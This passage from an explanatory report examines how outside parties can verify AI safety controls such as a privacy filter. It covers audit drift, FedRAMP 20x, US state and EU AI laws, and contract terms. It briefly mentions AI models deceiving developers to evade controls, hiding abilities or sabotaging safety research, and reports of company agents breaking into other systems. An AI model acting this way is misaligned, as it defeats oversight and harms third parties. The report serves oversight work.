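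Their exercise covered the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. The report came out on October 22, so its description of the system was already three months old.

### How a correct finding goes out of date

FedRAMP lists changes to settings, software, permissions and running processes among the common forms of drift. For an AI system, three kinds of change are especially likely to invalidate an auditor's findings.

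The first is a model update. If the new model writes "the neighbour at number 14" where the old one wrote "14 Alder Road", an unchanged filter that looks for full addresses will miss it. New routes are another common cause. The marketing department might connect the assistant to a messaging app without knowing that each route needs its own filter. Temporary exemptions cause drift more slowly. They stay in place until somebody remembers to remove them, and the broker who asked for one has no reason to remind anyone.

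An audit finding can go out of date quickly. Suppose the vendor makes ten changes a month that could affect the filter, and each has a 2% chance of breaking it on some route. The chance that the finding is still true after n changes is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after one month, 55% after three and 9% after a year. These figures are invented, and a careful vendor would do better, but an annual audit looks inadequate for software that changes every few days.

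An accident at Anthropic in 2025 shows that behaviour can also differ between servers without the company noticing. On August 5, some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a version that could read longer texts. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's account, this affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, the company changed how it distributed traffic, which increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests to the model were misrouted.

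Two other faults overlapped with this one. Anthropic explained that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause (InfoQ, 2025). It also admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). The company began to deploy fixes on September 2, four weeks after the first fault appeared.

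These faults made answers worse, and none of the accounts mentions a missing safeguard. But a filter missing from some servers would fail just as unevenly and would probably take longer to find, because users complain about garbled text but not about replies that look normal. An auditor who traced 100 random requests in early August would have had a 45% chance of missing the misrouted ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have had to trace 373 requests.

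The traffic change on August 29 also shows the risk of reviewing only changes to the filter itself. A vendor that does so would not review a change to how requests reach the servers, and the engineer making that change may have no reason to think about filters.

### Findings with an expiry date

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Suppose the vendor repairs the twelfth server, removes the broker's exemption and adds the filter to the nightly letters. The auditor traces 300 new replies and finds no gaps. The finding could read:

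> As of June 28, 2027, the privacy filter had checked all 300 replies that the auditor traced, 100 each from the website, the phone app and the call centre's interface. At 95% confidence, it left no more than 3% of replies unchecked on any one route. This finding doesn't cover the nightly letters. It applies only with model 4.2, filter rules 17, no exemptions and the current way of distributing traffic. It expires on September 28, 2027, or earlier if any of these conditions changes.

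The vendor's release software already detects when a version number changes, so it could mark the finding as lapsed without anyone having to decide. The September date covers changes that nobody recorded.

If the finding lapsed with every change and the auditor had to start again each time, the vendor would stop asking for audits. It is more practical to agree in advance which changes need which tests:

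| Change | Retest |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | Seeded tests on every route, with addresses written in several ways |
| New filter rules | The same tests, plus every case the filter has missed before |
| New route | A full sample of traced replies on that route |
| New way of distributing traffic | Traces through every server |
| New exemption | A check of its approval and end date, and a count of the replies that use it |
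| New colours on the website | None |

The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* sorted changes in a similar way. Cloud companies didn't have to announce routine, recurring changes. They had to notify customers of "adaptive" changes within ten business days of finishing them, and they were supposed to bring in an outside assessor before the largest changes, called "transformative". Under the current rules in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a company can act first in an emergency but must send the notices and complete the assessment afterwards.

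The categories are open to interpretation, so a vendor that updates its model every month could describe each update as routine and not report it. The insurer's contract should therefore list model updates explicitly, as the draft in the first section does in requiring ten days' notice.

Reviews done only after changes still miss faults that arise without a recorded change, such as a filter crashing or a repair coming undone. For example, Microsoft restored four kinds of log entry in its agent-building tool, but two of them were missing again a month later. Somebody has to keep checking for such faults even when nothing seems to have happened.

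### FedRAMP 20x

The US government has built much of 20x, the new version of its FedRAMP certification scheme, around such checks. Companies show that their protections work, mostly with automated measurements, instead of writing long security plans in Word and Excel templates as they did under the older version. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) scheduled applications to open in August 2026 for the first three of four classes, which run from A to D, the strictest. The older version will stop accepting new applicants after June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

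The scheme rests on short statements of what a secure service achieves. One in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the company manages its configuration automatically and keeps reviewing it for drift. Others are that it tests changes automatically throughout deployment, can generate an up-to-date inventory of its systems, and keeps a list of events to log and checks that the logging happens. The company chooses how to measure each one. FedRAMP (2026) sets the minimum number of automated checks and the amount of history:

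| Class | Automated checks for each indicator | Past results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Optional | Optional |
| B | One recommended | Recommended |
| C | At least two | At least 6 months |
| D | At least four | At least 18 months |

Class A is the easiest FedRAMP class to enter, and a company can qualify partly with a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report. FedRAMP wants the complete report and says it "is not particularly helpful" to answer its requirements with "see SOC 2 report".

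FedRAMP asks for evidence that a protection is in place and separate evidence that it works. For a firewall, the company first shows that its rules are set to block certain traffic, then that the traffic is really being blocked. The insurer's vendor could do the same for the privacy filter with four automated checks:

1. Every hour, a program compares the filter rules on each server with the approved version.
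2. Every hour, it counts the replies that left by each route and the filter decisions for them. If 4,120 replies left and the filter made 4,079 decisions, 41 replies went out unchecked.
3. Every day, it sends a seeded test by each route.
4. Every day, it lists the exemptions and reports any that have passed their end date.

The first check would have found the outdated server within an hour of its return from repair, and the second would have found the unfiltered replies without any sampling. The checks need to differ, because four programs that read the same settings file would all miss a crashed filter.

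Automated checks can fail too, and a check that has stopped running raises no alarms. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for the pilot, required checks of computer systems at least every seven or three days, depending on the level. A company had to treat a failure of the checking process like any other security weakness. Outside assessors had to determine whether the checks covered every system on the company's list, and could use a screenshot only to judge the process that produced it. The insurer's auditor could also switch off the filter on one server in a copy of the system and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

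FedRAMP also requires an outside assessment to be less than three months old when a company applies for Class B, C or D. An assessor can update an older one by reviewing only what has changed, but after nine months the company needs a new assessment. A certified company must repeat the assessment every year and can lose its certification if it neglects its continuing duties.

It is too early to know how well 20x works, since applications have been open for only a few months. 20x also covers cloud security in general, so a vendor could satisfy it without measuring whether its AI filter stops leaks. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* guidance is "intentionally vague" about what companies should do for each indicator, which suits a scheme for many different services but lets a company choose measurements that are easy to pass. The insurer can use the same method and write the four filter checks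 into its contract.

### Secrecy, security and cost

AI developers have understandable reasons to keep auditors out, because the filter's rules and the assistant's prompts are trade secrets and an auditor may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and give the auditor a summary. Since the auditor would have to trust the summary, it would be sensible to compare it with a few of the original passages, chosen at random.

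The security objection is stronger. A list of every route, exemption and outdated server would be very useful to a thief, and each auditor's account is another way into the vendor's systems. The vendor can reduce these risks by lending the auditor a computer that can read the records but not copy them, and by closing the account when the audit ends. The auditor can publish a short version of the report and give the full one to the vendor's board and, where appropriate, a regulator.

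Somebody has to decide what to leave out of the public version. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Their suspicion is reasonable, but publishing the location of an unfiltered route before the vendor has closed it would harm policyholders. As a compromise, the auditor could state how many passages the company removed, why it removed each one, and whether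 any of the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months may become too friendly with its staff, which adds to the problem of who pays them. Rotating them would help, but each new evaluator has to learn the system, and qualified people are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. That may be right for auditing a whole AI company, but one person who can read the code and another who understands sampling would probably be enough for the privacy filter.

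Cost is a reasonable objection to repeating a full audit after every change, but a much weaker one to automated checks, which are cheap to run once written. The hourly count of replies and filter decisions may be the easiest thing for the insurer to request, because it contains no trade secrets or policyholders' data and the vendor's software can send it automatically.

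## What can regulators and customers demand, and what follows from a false claim?

The vendor can refuse to send the insurer its hourly count of filter decisions unless a law or a contract requires it to, and few laws do. The new American statutes on AI safety apply to the largest developers and the most serious risks, so the insurer will probably get more from its contract than from them.

### Five kinds of legal power

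California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most powerful models (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively). The EU's AI Act is broader. These laws give outsiders quite different opportunities to check a control.

| Power | What it lets somebody verify | Where it exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | What the company claims to do | All three states |
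| Ban on false statements | Nothing directly, but a lie can be costly if evidence turns up | All three states, general consumer law |
| Incident reports | That something went badly wrong | All three states, EU |
| Audit | Whether an outsider thinks the company followed its own plan | Illinois |
| Inspection | Whether the control works, if the regulator tests it | EU |

The dates and penalties also differ:

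| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 | Disclosure statements in January 2027, safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
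| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | 15 days, less for the worst cases | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework for "catastrophic" risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A leaked address falls far below this threshold, so the law wouldn't cover the insurer's privacy filter even if a large developer had built it.

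The most useful part of SB 53 for anyone checking controls is that a developer must follow the framework it writes for itself. If the framework promises a filter on every route and one route has none, California's attorney general can sue. But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so someone has to notice the missing filter before the state can act.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added that exemption while the bill was pending and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the law's main duties cover.

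Incident reports would rarely reveal a missing control. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could be off for a month without meeting that definition, as long as nobody was hurt.

An employee might report the missing filter instead. SB 53 protects staff who tell the authorities about a violation, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found the fault by chance, as Koza did at Georgia Tech, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

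New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It is close to California's law, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will report incidents to that department, and both the department and the attorney general can enforce parts of the Act. By requiring developers to state their safeguards precisely, the new office could fix a weakness that took only weeks to appear in California.

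### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

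OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests.

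Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

An auditor with full access to OpenAI's systems could not have settled this. The records might show exactly which safeguards were on at the release, and both sides might accept them, but they would still disagree about whether the framework required more. Even on OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on an ability that nobody can yet measure directly. A testable version, with invented details, might read:

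> Before releasing a model rated "high" for cybersecurity, the company switches on the five safeguards in Appendix B for every user. It may leave them off only if, in a named test, the model completes fewer than 20% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours.

The 20% might be badly chosen, but an outsider could check whether the company had kept to it.

SB 53 gives companies a reason not to be this specific. A developer that names five safeguards risks a penalty if it fails to use one, but it risks much less if it promises only "appropriate safeguards". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law basically asks companies to adopt a plan of their choice and not violate it or lie about it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices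 California still has to make.

If the case reached court, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. The law exempts good-faith statements from its ban on false statements, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public charge, settlement or ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the allegation remains unproved.

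### Does an Illinois auditor have to test anything?

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of these developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The statute is less clear about that than the law firm suggests.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The Act does not expressly require the auditor to send a test message, trace a live request or try an approval gate, so an auditor could argue that reading policies, minutes and the developer's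 own test results was enough.

A good argument against that reading is that the developer must comply with its framework and the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards. If the developer promises a working filter in its framework, an auditor who has seen only the policy has little evidence that the developer kept the promise. A court could also hold AI auditors to the accountants' rule that inquiry alone is not enough. Much will depend on what the first auditors do in 2028. The audit report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so unless the developer redacts that part, readers should be able to see whether anybody tested a control.

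The Act allows the developer to restrict note-taking and copying and to require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but they make the audit harder to check afterwards because the auditor may leave with few records. The developer publishes a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and sends the same version to the state. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the audit provision allows redactions there too.

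Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a customer can't sue under it. California and Virginia passed laws in 2026 on who may audit, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains.

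Companies also have a legal reason to prefer bland findings. Cooley warns that an audit report could become evidence in an investigation or a lawsuit and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential.

Other countries' laws mention testing explicitly. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The repeat testing also helps address drift. But the value of required testing depends on the quality of the available tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. This is a serious problem when assessing catastrophic risks, but a much smaller one when checking whether a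 filter is on.

### Inspection under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires some runtime controls. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and under other articles both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand and override its output and stop the system. It generally doesn't require someone to approve each action, so a system with a good stop button but no $5,000 approval gate could comply.

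The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own systems and sign a declaration that they comply. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not handling claims for flooded kitchens, so it probably wouldn't cover the insurer's assistant.

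The Act gives regulators stronger inspection powers than any of the three state laws. National authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and, if documents and tests don't settle the matter, its source code. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already evaluate them, including by simulated attack. The European Commission can also evaluate such a model itself, through its programming interface or source code. An official with that access could run the tests an Illinois auditor may skip. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

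### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the companies would work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. The companies also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In August, OpenAI had asked California to require monitoring of models during development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one executive at an AI company said this could also burden smaller competitors.

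The accord had no dates until December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
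| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Outsiders can easily check some of this, such as whether a company has an auditor under contract on December 31, provided it names the firm. But as Stan notes, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor may also be hired a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. A board committee that meets on January 31 could review standards adopted that morning, with no evidence that the controls had worked over any period.

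The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". One company could take this to mean a team with access to live systems, and another a quarterly meeting. The accord sets no penalty for either, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

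A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company advertises it. If a signatory told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models but had not hired one, it could face a case under the ordinary law on deceptive claims.

### Deceptive claims

This law is older than the AI statutes and covers far more companies, including the insurer's vendor. The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a vendor that advertises a 99% hit rate should already have the test results.

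In August 2025, the FTC finalised a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing put the accuracy at 53% on general text, barely better than chance, and that the underlying model had been built for academic writing. The settlement imposed no fine, but it requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims, keep that evidence and notify customers of the order.

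The case was fairly simple because a test could contradict the 98% figure. The FTC would have had a harder time challenging a claim of "industry-leading detection". So the general law, like SB 53, has the side effect of exposing companies to less risk when their claims are vague than when they are precise. Customers can counter this by refusing to buy on vague claims.

The consequences of a false claim depend heavily on who relied on it. Georgia Tech's contracting arm paid to settle allegations involving government money, whereas Zoom paid no fine over its claims to ordinary users. The insurer can complain to the FTC, which can then demand internal documents from the vendor, but the insurer can't sue under the FTC Act. It would have to rely on its contract, the law of misrepresentation or, in some states, a consumer-protection law that businesses can use.

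### New York City's hiring law

A disclosure duty also needs somebody to enforce it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

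The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right office. Better call handling would help, but the larger problem is that rejected applicants seldom know software was involved. Policyholders likewise seldom know when a privacy filter is missing.

The state laws on frontier models may see better compliance with their publication requirements, because they cover perhaps a dozen companies and journalists would notice a missing framework within days. But that doesn't make it easier to find out whether a published framework is true. For that, the attorney general would need a complaint, an insider or an audit that tested the controls.

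### Terms that make verification possible

The insurer can write most of what these laws leave out into its contract. It should start with the vendor's claims, because many software contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed document replaces everything the vendor said before. A promise on the product page or in a sales presentation may then be of little use in a contract dispute. The contract or an attached schedule therefore has to include the testable version of the privacy promise from the first section.

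The other terms follow from the checks in earlier sections. Their chances with a small buyer are estimates.

| Term | What to ask for | Can a small buyer get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testable claims | The control, the routes, the hit rate and what happens when the control fails | Partly: written answers to specific questions, attached to the contract |
| Log export | Every tool call and filter decision, in a format software can read, within a day | Often, if the product already has an export function |
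| Permission to test | Seeded tests by any route, without notice, using made-up records | Sometimes, with a daily limit |
| Notice of changes | Ten days' warning of a new model, filter, route or exemption | Usually only the notice that every customer gets |
| Audit rights | Access to settings, records and staff, once a year and after a serious failure | Seldom: expect a SOC 2 report instead |
| Remedies | Refunds, repair deadlines and a right to leave | A right to leave, perhaps; large damages, no |

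An audit right needs more detail than most contracts give it. A clause such as "The customer may audit the vendor on reasonable notice" lets the vendor decide what the auditor sees. The insurer should name the evidence in the contract, such as the filter rules on each server, the exemption list and 300 traced replies, and say who pays. A common compromise is that the customer pays unless the audit finds a serious breach. The right also binds only the vendor, so if the filter runs at the model supplier, the customer gets no more access than the vendor's own contract with the supplier allows.

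The EU's digital-resilience law, DORA, requires most insurers and banks to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A medium-sized European insurer negotiating such a contract can therefore tell the vendor that the insurer isn't allowed to sign without those rights.

A dental practice with six employees probably can't get a large vendor to change its standard terms. It can still email the vendor three questions before buying: whether the filter checks replies on every route, what happens if the filter fails, and whether the practice can export the full log. Clear written answers take the vendor little effort, and if they turn out to be untrue, they would be much better evidence of a false claim than a slogan. A refusal to answer is also useful to know about before paying. The practice should also prefer a monthly contract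 to a three-year one, because leaving may be its only remedy.

### When the promise turns out to be false

Suppose the insurer pays the vendor $365,000 a year and discovers that the filter was missing from the call centre's route for 30 days. If nobody's address leaked, the insurer may struggle to prove any loss, and without a loss a court might award it very little. If an address did leak and the insurer's costs came to $2 million, a standard clause that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees would limit the claim to $365,000.

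The contract should therefore attach a consequence to the missing control itself:

> The vendor refunds the fee for each day on which more than 0.1% of replies on any route went out without a filter decision. A day without complete records counts as such a day. After ten such days in a year, the insurer may end the contract at once and recover any fees paid in advance. The cap on liability does not apply if the vendor knew that the filter was off and did not tell the insurer within two working days.

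For the 30 days, the insurer would get back $30,000 without having to prove that anything leaked. A much larger sum might deter the vendor more, but American courts can refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is out of proportion to the likely loss. The right to leave is probably worth more to the insurer than the refund, because the vendor would lose the rest of the contract.

The rule about missing records removes the vendor's incentive to keep poor ones. The last sentence gives the vendor a reason to report a failure early, since silence could cost far more than the refund. A vendor might then try to avoid discovering failures, but that would be difficult because the insurer would receive the same hourly count.
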